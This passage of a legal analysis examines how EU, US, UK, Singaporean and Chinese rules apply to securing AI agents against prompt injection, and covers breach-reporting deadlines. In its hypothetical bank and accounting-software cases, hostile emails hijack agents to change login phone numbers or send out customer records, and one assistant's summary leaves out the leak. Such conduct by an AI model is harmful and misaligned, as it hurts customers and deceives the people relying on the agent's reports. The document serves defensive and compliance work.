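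CEN-CENELEC likewise writes in the draft standard that "it is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks." If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a data breach by hackers does not by itself prove that security was inappropriate under the GDPR (case C-340/21). The case arose after hackers took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The GDPR requires organisations to manage the risk of breaches, but not to eliminate it.

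But the court also ruled that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate, and that national judges must examine their substance. A policy and a signed risk assessment are not enough. A company could carefully document that its only protection was a filter such as PIGuard, but its agent would still be easy to attack, because PIGuard did much worse against generated attacks than against fixed ones.

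On the competing reading, a company should not deploy some uses at all, because the remaining risk is too high however well the company documents it. Article 9 of the AI Act best supports this reading. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and it allows only remaining risk that the provider judges acceptable. If no available measure makes the remaining risk acceptable, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. These can include prompt injection, because the provider can reduce its consequences by removing permissions from the system, even if it cannot stop the model from following injected instructions.

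The GDPR also implies that thorough paperwork is not always sufficient. If an assessment shows that processing would still pose a high risk to people after the company's safeguards, the company must consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority can forbid the processing.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act offer a comparison from another part of the Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited certain AI systems that can generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system was not made for this purpose but such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, the provider may offer it only with reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. Providers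 must also allow for foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards, which would include jailbreaks. The legislature therefore accepted imperfect safeguards against misuse but banned systems whose safeguards are too weak. Article 15 has no equivalent explanation, and a court might not apply this one to it.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, on the basis of their risk assessment and where applicable, to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This more plausibly refers to particular exploitable flaws, such as the route by which data could leave Copilot in EchoLeak, than to the well-known general weakness of language models to prompt injection. If the general weakness counted, nobody could sell an email agent in the EU after 11 December 2027. The Act also requires measures that limit the impact of incidents, which implies that some attacks will succeed. Still,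 a manufacturer that knows of a working attack on its own product and ships the product unchanged would struggle to argue that it complied.

The two readings differ little if "appropriate" describes the whole system and not only the model. Recital 76 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) supports that broader scope, since it refers to security controls and the underlying infrastructure. A provider can then lower the risk to an acceptable level by restricting what the model can do when an attack succeeds. The provider needs documentation under either reading, because it can't prove compliance without it. The readings produce different results mainly when an agent's dangerous permission is also what makes it useful, such as the power to pay invoices from unknown suppliers without anyone's approval. The stricter reading seems right in those cases, because documented effort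 doesn't make security appropriate when the likely harm is serious and hard to undo and nothing outside the model prevents it.

The stricter reading is weak because no law sets a tolerable rate of successful attacks, and measured rates depend heavily on the test. It is also unclear which defences count as the state of the art. The term usually means the best measures available in practice, which need not include every research prototype. A regulator that required CaMeL, for example, would make companies accept an agent that may complete far fewer tasks. A regulator could more easily require measures that every company can already take, such as removing unneeded tools.

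### The unfinished standard

A harmonised standard could settle some of this. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one in support of a law. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the published standard and, if the text accurately reflects the law, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't has to show compliance some other way.

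The standard for Article 15(5), prEN 18282, is still a draft. A Luxembourg government list on Portail Qualité, which is more recent than the first published AI Act standard, shows it as under development. The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and the German standards body DIN (2026) took comments until 15 July. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Following the standard creates no presumption of conformity until its reference appears in the Official Journal.

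The draft could still change, or it could go through quickly with known faults. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If the national members respond positively, the two bodies can skip the usual final vote and leave comments for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, experts' objections to its treatment of prompt injection might not affect the version that providers use in December 2027.

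The only AI Act standard with legal effect so far concerns quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life. A provider that follows only this standard can show how it organises its work, but not that its agent resists attack. Digital Policy Alert says EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October. If prEN 18282 appears in January and also takes about three months to gain legal effect, it would do so about seven months before Article 15 applies to stand-alone systems.

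The draft's contents list indicates what providers should prepare for. It has clauses on accepting risk, adversarial testing, red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. Another clause covers assumptions about what the attacker knows, which could include adaptive testing. The clause on threats to generative AI is only about a page long, while the five attacks named in the AI Act get about ten pages in total, with separate headings for each of the Act's five verbs.

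CEN-CENELEC also leaves conventional cybersecurity outside the draft's scope. A provider could follow the draft in full and still lose customer records to stolen access tokens, as happened to customers of Salesloft's Drift. The Cyber Resilience Act has its own standards, and the first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

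Outsiders can't easily check how the experts reached their decisions. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders must also pay to read the draft, which DIN sells from €149.80. That price may put off a small charity that wants to comment.

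### A bank's email agent

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service agent on a rented language model. The agent reads incoming email, looks up the customer's record, answers questions and can change the customer's address or phone number. An attacker sends an email containing text that makes the agent replace a customer's phone number with the attacker's. The bank sends login codes to that number, so the attacker is much closer to taking over the account.

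The agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, but not updating a phone number. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification discuss human oversight and complex or interconnected systems. The bank should check the final version, particularly if its agent feeds another system that makes credit decisions. If the agent itself began to assess overdraft applications, Article 15 would apply to it from 2 December 2027, subject to the exemption for older systems.

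The bank cannot wait until then, because the GDPR and DORA already apply. EU payment law also requires strong customer authentication, meaning at least two independent proofs of identity, for remote actions that carry a risk of payment fraud. Changing the phone number that receives login codes seems to be such an action. The Cyber Resilience Act probably does not cover an agent the bank runs only for itself, but it may cover a banking app the bank supplies to customers.

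The bank could design the agent in several ways:

| Design | What a successful injection could do | Would the security be appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes details whenever an email seems genuine | Replace the phone number and open the way to the account | Very hard to defend |
| The agent prepares a change and the customer confirms it in the bank's app | Create a false request that the customer can reject | Probably, if the app shows exactly what will change |
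| The agent drafts replies and an employee makes changes after checking the customer's identity | Mislead the employee | Probably, but at a higher cost in staff time |

Letting the agent decide alone is hard to defend under either reading of "appropriate", even with a very resistant model. If 200 hostile emails arrived in a year and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one hijacked phone number would be 63%. The number of emails is invented, but a bank is an obvious target. A filter would lower the risk, and the bank could document the filter, the tests and the board's acceptance of the remaining risk. But under the GDPR, a regulator would also consider what better protection would cost. Confirmation in an app that customers already have is cheap, and it does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

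If the bank sends the confirmation request to the new phone number, the attacker can approve it. The bank has to send the request through the app or contact details that it held before the email arrived. The app should also show the new number from the tool call itself, not from the agent's summary.

Confirmation does not prevent leaks, because someone could use the agent to obtain a customer's balance without changing anything. The agent reads strangers' emails, can open private records and sends replies, so it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. The bank could let the agent open only the record linked to the sender's registered address, and have it send account information only to the customer's secure inbox in the app. A forged sender address might still make the agent open the wrong record, but the answer would go to the real customer. DORA's rule on limiting access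 supports such restrictions.

Not every action needs the same protection. If the agent can also freeze a lost card, waiting for the customer to confirm may give a thief time to spend money. Without that confirmation, an attacker could use the agent to freeze other people's cards, which would usually be a nuisance but occasionally worse, for example if the customer were stranded abroad. But the bank can reverse a freeze in minutes. It could reasonably let the agent freeze a card based on an email alone, provided it limits how many cards the agent can freeze in an hour and requires strong authentication to unfreeze them.

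## What security do the United States, Britain and other countries require?

The United States has no general federal law on the security of AI systems. An American company that connects an agent to its customers' data has to follow older rules on consumer protection, finance and health. These rules mostly require reasonable security, and the company has to work out what that means for a language model. Britain also relies on general law, but its government has written a detailed voluntary code for AI. China has binding rules for generative AI, although they deal more with a model's output than with preventing attackers from hijacking it.

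### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices by most American businesses, though not by banks. Section 5 does not mention computers or AI, but the FTC has used it against companies with poor security. The agency had brought more than 90 data security cases by February 2026, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026).

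A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes an online shop's agent send a stranger the order histories of other customers. Those customers could not have prevented it. The agent's quicker answers benefit everyone, but the FTC could argue that the agent would answer just as quickly if it could open only the sender's own orders.

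Deception can be easier to prove, because the FTC can compare what a company claims with what its product does. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. In a post on AI and consumer harm, the FTC (2025) listed several cases about exaggerated claims for AI products, including one against Evolv Technologies over a security-screening system. A supplier that promises to stop every prompt injection risks a similar case, because nobody knows how to do that.

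The FTC's ordinary security cases are also relevant to agents. In December 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Illuminate Education, a supplier of school software, after a breach that exposed data on about 10 million students. The FTC alleged that the hacker had used the login details of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. An agent that keeps access it no longer needs creates much the same weakness, which a regulator can recognise without understanding language models.

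The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Instead, it obtains an order setting rules for the company, and can seek fines if the company breaks them. The order has to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required reasonable security without saying what that involved. Orders can be costly even without a fine. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete facial recognition models, and such models typically cost millions to develop, according to *Consumer protection in the age of AI* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP reads the FTC's approach as making AI developers responsible for securing their models as well as their data.

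Companies have little current guidance. Under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC has withdrawn much of what his predecessor published, according to Privacy Security Academy. In a policy statement proposed on 1 July 2026, the FTC confirms that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, but the statement is about companies that secretly steer their own systems' answers, not outsiders who take over an agent. The FTC proposed it in response to an executive order on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" (FTC, 2026).

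### The Safeguards Rule

The FTC's Safeguards Rule is much more specific. It applies to financial businesses under the FTC's authority, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. Each must put a qualified person in charge of security, assess its risks in writing, and introduce safeguards against them. It must also encrypt customer information, require more than one proof of identity at login, and check that its suppliers can protect the data. A business that does not monitor its systems continuously must commission a penetration test every year and scan for known flaws every six months. Businesses with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of these requirements, including the written risk assessment and the tests.

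The rule does not mention AI and was evidently written with people in mind. It limits "authorized users" to the customer information they need, and defines them as employees, contractors, agents, customers and other persons. The agents in that list are human representatives. Even so, it would be a poor reading of the rule for a mortgage broker to restrict each employee's access but run its software agent under an account that can open every loan application. The software works on behalf of an employee who may see only certain files, and the duty to control the risks in the written assessment applies whether a person or a program opens the files.

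The rule's definition of a security event covers the misuse of an information system as well as unauthorised access to one. A lawyer could argue that a confused deputy attack involves no unauthorised access, because the agent has permission to open the file, but it is much harder to argue that nobody misused the system.

### Health data

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects electronic health information. It applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearing houses that process their claims, and the "business associates" that handle patient data for any of them. If a hospital's agent sends patient records to a model through a reseller, the reseller and the inference provider will usually both count as business associates. The data may pass through them only under contracts that require each company to protect it.

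The organisation has to analyse the risks to patient data and reduce them to a "reasonable and appropriate" level. It must guard against threats it could reasonably anticipate, control who can open records and log who opens them. These requirements don't mention AI, but prompt injection has come first in three editions of OWASP's list, so a hospital that installed an agent in 2026 could hardly claim it had no reason to expect such an attack.

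In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule. The current rule lets an organisation replace or omit some measures, including encryption, if it documents why they are not reasonable in its case. The proposal would remove most of that freedom. It would also require a technology inventory, vulnerability scans every six months and a penetration test every year. In its commentary on the proposal, the department says an organisation should include AI tools that handle patient data in its inventory and consider them in its risk analysis.

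The government has since classed the proposal as a "long-term action" and moved the expected date of final action from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that the new date is a planning estimate. The existing rule applies in the meantime. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026) says the description of the proposal has not changed since spring 2025. The department presented the proposal mainly as added detail, but Bourque (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, considers the changes significant and says health care providers criticized them. A hospital would be unwise to plan around either the date or the exact text.

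### New York's financial regulation

The New York Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, applies to banks, insurers and other businesses the department licenses. They must limit each user's access to what the job requires, review that access at least once a year, test their systems, and set security conditions for suppliers. Every April the most senior executive and the head of security sign either a certificate that the business materially complied during the previous year or an admission that it did not. Signing the certificate gives both of them a personal reason to ask what the company's AI agents can do.

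Part 500's definition of a cybersecurity event also includes misuse and unsuccessful attempts. A failed attempt to hijack an agent by email fits the definition, although very few such attempts would be serious enough to report.

In October 2024 the department sent the industry a letter about AI that explains how to apply Part 500 to four risks: criminals who use AI to impersonate people, criminals who use it to improve their attacks, the theft of the large amounts of data that AI systems hold, and dependence on suppliers. The letter creates no new duties and does not list prompt injection among the risks. Its closest suggestion is that companies using AI products consider monitoring for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract confidential information.

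That would help against someone who types hostile requests into a bank's chatbot, but it would do little against indirect injection, where the employee's own query is ordinary. If the bank with the email agent in the previous section were in New York, Part 500's limits on access would protect its customers better than this advice.

### State laws on AI and privacy

State laws written for AI add few security requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. Like Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, this requirement concerns the security of the model itself and does not oblige a company that rents the model to secure its agent. New York's governor signed a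 similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Colorado's AI law of 2024 was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

California's privacy law matters more to the average business. It requires reasonable security for personal information. If poor security leads to the theft of certain kinds of data, people can sue for fixed damages without proving that they lost money. Even $100 each for 100,000 customers comes to $10 million. Under rules in force since January 2026, businesses whose data processing poses a significant risk must also have their cybersecurity audited. Those with annual revenue above $100 million must certify their first audit by 1 April 2028.

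### Britain's general duty and its AI code

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 32, when it left the EU, so a British company has much the same security duty as a French one. The British data protection regulator's guidance on AI describes some attacks on models, such as recovering personal data from a trained model and feeding a model misleading inputs.

The regulator's fines show what security it expects. In October 2025 it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 attack in which hackers stole data on 6.6 million people. Capita had not done enough to stop an intruder from gaining higher privileges and moving between its systems, and it took 58 hours to act properly on an alert. No language model was involved, but an agent with broad permissions and nobody watching its alerts would have the same faults.

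The British government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Under the code, developers should design systems to withstand hostile inputs. An AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and the risk of granting them should be assessed. Developers should tell the system's operator about any threat they cannot resolve, so that the operator can plan for it.

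Prompt injection is the obvious example of such a threat. A developer that follows the code has to tell the customer that the model may still obey hostile text, even if it has passed a test. The customer can then decide which tools to connect. This requirement is more useful than a general instruction to be secure, and meeting it takes the developer little effort, though the developer may lose a sale.

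The standards body ETSI (2025) turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025, with 13 principles divided into 72 more detailed ones across five phases of a system's life. In December, ETSI published a full European standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard also draws on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists indirect prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks the standard addresses.

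EN 304 223 is easy to confuse with prEN 18282, the unfinished standard for Article 15 of the AI Act. EN 304 223 is complete, but following it does not create a legal presumption that a system meets Article 15. A company can use EN 304 223 now to structure its work, or make it binding between two parties by writing it into their contract.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain also has network security regulations from 2018, which cover essential services and certain digital companies, such as cloud providers. According to DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, these organisations must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems their services depend on. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules on reporting incidents and extend the regulations to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt and to medium and large managed service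 providers, which run other organisations' IT. A company that operates agents inside its clients' networks might count as a managed service provider, depending on what else it does for them.

While the Bill was in Parliament, ministers decided that it should deal with AI more directly. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* on 12 October that the government was considering how the Bill could protect against AI cyber risks and loss of control. He mentioned reporting near misses and learning from incidents. The government proposed an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow.

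Smith (2026) describes a much broader power in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In Smith's account, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Both descriptions may be right, because a government can ask for a wide power and intend to use it modestly. Later regulations would determine how much of the power applies to companies in practice. Others think the Bill does too little. Martin (2026) reports in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee found it lacked necessary security standards.

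The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). The Bill's duties will start in phases after it passes (ADS, *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*). Compliance Hub (2026) expects most to take effect around 2028, though that depends on regulations the government has yet to make. Until then, British companies have to rely on the existing regulations, data protection law and advice, including the guidance on agents that the NCSC issued with its foreign counterparts (summarised in Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*).

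### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and, unlike most of the rules above, deals specifically with agents. It recommends that before deploying an agent, companies assess which data and outside systems it can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. It also advises them to limit the agent's tools and autonomy based on that assessment, and to plan for attacks such as memory poisoning and tool misuse.

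It also asks companies to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and warns that people may come to trust an agent too much. The procurement agent that could change contracts and approve payments would do badly in such an assessment, because its actions are hard to reverse and it reads messages from outsiders.

Ignoring the framework is not itself illegal, but Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act requires "reasonable security arrangements" for personal data, and the regulator can fine a large company up to 10% of its turnover in Singapore. If an agent leaked customer records, the company would have to explain why it thought its arrangements were reasonable. That would be harder if the government had published better arrangements and the company had never read them.

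### China's rules for generative AI

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have been binding since 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a company that uses an agent only for its own staff. Providers must use lawful training data, protect what users enter and deal with illegal output. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other government departments enforce the measures and can order a provider to suspend its service.

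In China's rules, "security" has a wider meaning than in the American and British ones, and includes political and social harm from a model's answers. In a 2024 technical document to guide the assessments, officials asked providers to test a model with questions it should refuse, and they set a minimum refusal rate of 95%. They also told providers to monitor inputs for malicious content, including injection attacks, but the document gave this far less space. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document in November 2025.

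The refusal test checks the behaviour that jailbreaks try to defeat. However, a model could refuse every question in a fixed set and still comply with a reworded request or follow an instruction hidden in an email. A Chinese provider can therefore meet a demanding, binding AI requirement and remain badly exposed to indirect injection.

### Binding rules and specific advice

| Rule | Binding or voluntary | General or specific to AI | Who enforces it |
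|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Binding | General | FTC |
| Safeguards Rule | Binding | General | FTC |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | General | Department of Health and Human Services; state attorneys general can also sue |
| New York's Part 500 | Binding; the AI letter is guidance | General; the letter is specific to AI | Department of Financial Services |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding | Specific to AI | State attorney general |
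| UK GDPR, Article 32 | Binding | General | Data protection regulator |
| British network security regulations | Binding | General | Regulators for each sector |
| British AI code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Specific to AI | Nobody, unless a contract includes them |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Specific to AI agents | Nobody |
| China's generative AI measures | Binding | Specific to AI | Cyberspace Administration and other departments |

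Most of the rules that carry penalties don't mention prompt injection, and the most useful advice on it is in voluntary guidance. A regulator deciding what was "reasonable" or "appropriate" can still consider what that guidance recommended at the time. The regulator cannot treat the British code as law, and a company may have good reasons to protect its system differently. But the recommendations overlap so much, particularly on limiting an agent's permissions, that a company in any of these countries would struggle to justify giving an agent access to everything.

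General rules can also apply to new technology without being amended, as the Safeguards Rule did when companies began to give language models access to loan files. More specific rules, such as those about model outputs, can fail to cover an attack that leaves the output looking normal. But a general rule leaves a small mortgage broker to work out how "authorized users" applies to a software agent, probably without a lawyer who knows about prompt injection.

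Regulators have more precedents for ordinary security failures than for hijacked models. In July 2023, South Korea's data protection regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for reporting a leak late. A bug in ChatGPT had shown some users other people's payment details. The leak affected 687 people in South Korea and involved no attacker.

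## When must an attack be reported, and to whom?

After a single attack, several organisations may have to report it, to different authorities and by different deadlines, or none may have to. Each organisation's duties depend on its role. The maker of a product must report attacks on it, the organisation responsible for personal data must report leaks of that data, and a bank must report serious technology problems.

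The table lists the main duties. The Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines come from its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website. A CSIRT is a national computer security incident response team, and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Rule | Who reports, and what triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14(1) | A manufacturer, when a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in its product | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a notification, and a final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | A CSIRT and ENISA; affected users |
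| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14(3) | A manufacturer, after a severe incident affecting its product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, and a final report one month after the 72-hour notification | A CSIRT and ENISA; affected users |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | A controller, after a personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours; people at high risk without undue delay | Data protection authority; people at high risk |
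| NIS2, Article 23 | An essential or important organisation, after a significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, and a final report one month after the 72-hour notification | A CSIRT or other national authority |
| DORA, Article 19 | A financial company, after a major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware; then an intermediate report within 72 hours and a final one within a month | Financial regulator |
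| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system, after a serious incident | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023 | A listed company, after an incident it judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The SEC, in a public filing |
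| HIPAA Breach Notification Rule | A health care organisation, after a breach of unsecured patient information | 60 days after discovery; for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, the government report can wait until 60 days after the year ends | Affected people and the health department; the media for large breaches |

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls the European deadlines "only superficially similar", because the thresholds and recipients differ and the reporting periods start at different times. A manufacturer's 72-hour period may begin well after its customer's. The SEC's four-day period begins only when the company decides that the incident is material, but the company must not delay that decision unreasonably.

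Article 73 of the AI Act will have little effect until December 2027, when the first rules for high-risk systems start to apply. Under Article 55, makers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

Some of the other laws in the previous two sections also set deadlines. Britain kept the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, and New York's Part 500 has the same one. The FTC's Safeguards Rule allows 30 days when a breach affects at least 500 consumers.

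### The GDPR deadline has not changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when the risk to people is high. The proposal belongs to the Digital Omnibus package and is separate from the amendments that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules; those amendments are already law. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that on 20 August 2026 the proposal was still awaiting a committee decision in the European Parliament and the 72-hour rule remained binding. Addleshaw Goddard also described the proposal as unfinished in its advice on the September deadline, so companies should keep planning for 72 hours.

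The package would also create a single reporting point for cybersecurity and data incidents. A company would no longer have to file the same facts on several websites, but it would still have to work out which laws applied and when each report was due.

### Two kinds of report under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. A serious flaw alone does not have to be reported. On the known facts, EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, would not have counted as an exploited vulnerability, because only researchers had used it.

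An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. It is also severe if it has put, or could put, malicious code into the product or a user's systems. The altered version of Amazon Q Developer would probably count as severe if it appeared today, because the product shipped with malicious code, even though the code didn't work. Cline's altered release is harder to classify because the program it installed was legitimate.

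The deadline for the final report depends on whether it covers a vulnerability or a severe incident. A vulnerability report describes the fix, so the manufacturer has 14 days from when a corrective or mitigating measure is available. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, but a mitigating measure such as turning off a tool would be enough to start the 14 days. For a severe incident, the manufacturer has one month from its 72-hour notification, whether or not it has fixed anything. Some summaries miss this difference. The law firm CMS, for example, gives 14 days for both.

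The duty covers products that were on sale before the Act, including those their makers no longer support. Like the rest of the Act, it generally does not cover services used only through a web browser. A company that only uses someone else's product does not have to report under this law, though it may have to under the others.

A manufacturer files one notification on a platform run by ENISA, addressed to the CSIRT of the country where it makes most of its decisions about product security. A manufacturer with no EU base uses the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, the country of its importer, then of its distributor, then of most of its users. If the platform is down, ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) advises waiting to file until it works again, though the manufacturer can contact the CSIRT directly while it waits.

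Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Under Article 17(4), reporting does not by itself increase a company's liability.

### A leak that nobody noticed for nine days

Suppose an Irish company sells accounting software that small businesses install on their computers. The software includes an assistant that reads email, opens customer records and sends messages, and part of the assistant runs on the company's servers. The company is the product's manufacturer, and it is also a processor under the GDPR because it handles data for its customers. A furniture shop that uses the software is the controller of its own customer records.

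| Time in October 2026 | What happens | Which clocks start or run out |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5th, 10:00 | A stranger's email makes the assistant send out records of 1,200 of the shop's customers. Its summary to the owner leaves this out | None, because nobody knows |
| Wednesday 14th, 09:00 | The owner finds the message in the sent folder | The shop's 72 hours under the GDPR start |
| 09:30 | The owner complains to the software company | The company must investigate at once but is probably not yet "aware" |
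| 14:00 | Engineers find the stranger's email and the tool call that followed it | The company's 24 and 72 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act start |
| 17:00 | The company sends its early warning | It meets the 24-hour deadline with 21 hours to spare |
| 19:00 | The company finds the same attack on two other customers and tells them | Their own 72 hours under the GDPR start |
| Friday 16th, 12:00 | An update makes the assistant ask before it writes to a new address | The 14 days for the final report on the vulnerability start, ending on 30 October |
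| Saturday 17th, 09:00 | | The shop's GDPR report is due |
| 14:00 | | The company's 72-hour notification is due |
| 19:00 | | The other two customers' GDPR reports are due |

All the 72-hour deadlines fall on a Saturday, because weekend hours count. The shop cannot wait for the software company to finish its investigation, but it can report what it knows and add the rest later. If the records include bank details, the risk to customers is probably high, and the shop must tell them too.

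As a processor of this data, the software company must inform each controller without undue delay, but the GDPR's 72-hour deadline does not apply to it. The other two businesses become aware of the leak when the company calls them at 19:00. A slow supplier can therefore delay a customer's report without the customer violating the GDPR, although the people whose data leaked would learn about it later.

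ENISA's platform may show the company the wrong deadline for the 72-hour notification. In the release described in October, the platform counted 48 hours from the early warning. Because the company sent its warning promptly, the platform would show a deadline of Friday at 17:00, 21 hours before the legal one. ENISA plans to correct this.

The leak may be a severe incident as well as an exploited vulnerability. On the platform, the company must choose one type for each notification, and the Act does not specify whether a single notification can cover both. If the company also files an incident notification on Saturday 17 October, the final report on the incident is due by 17 November. The CSIRTs have to offer manufacturers help with such questions, so it would be sensible for the company to ask them.

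More clocks would start if the facts were slightly different:

- If the shop were a bank and classified the leak as major at 11:00 on Wednesday, its first DORA notification would be due at 15:00.
- If it were an American clinic, it would have to notify its patients by 13 December. But HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. If that was 5 October, the deadline would be 4 December.
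- If the software company were listed in the United States and decided on Monday 19 October that the leak was material, it would have to file by Friday 23 October. A leak from three small businesses would rarely be material.
- If the software company were also a cloud provider under NIS2, it would have to decide whether the incident was significant. An EU implementing regulation sets out criteria for cloud providers and several similar businesses.

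The assistant is not high-risk, so the AI Act adds no reporting duty. If it were recruitment software in 2028, the provider would have to decide whether the leak was a "serious incident". That term covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right, but it is debatable whether one leak of names and addresses is serious enough to count.

### Is susceptibility to prompt injection a "vulnerability"?

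The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Read literally, this covers any assistant that might follow instructions in hostile text. On a narrower reading, the vulnerability is a specific flaw in a product, such as the accounting assistant's ability to write to a new address without asking.

The literal reading fits the word "susceptibility", but it would exclude most new attacks from a rule meant to warn the authorities about them. ENISA explains that a manufacturer need not report a vulnerability if it already knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting it. If the general weakness were the vulnerability, a company that had seen one real injection against its assistant in 2025 could argue that it never had to report another, because later attacks would exploit the same vulnerability.

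The narrower reading also better fits the final report, which must describe the vulnerability's severity and the update or other measure that addresses it. A company can do that for a missing approval step, but it can say little useful about how all language models process text.

The narrow reading could still let a manufacturer avoid reporting an attack that exploited no identifiable flaw except the model's tendency to follow instructions, which counts in favour of the literal reading. The duty to report severe incidents limits that risk, because it doesn't depend on finding a vulnerability. If sensitive customer records reach a stranger, the manufacturer probably has to report the incident however it describes the cause.

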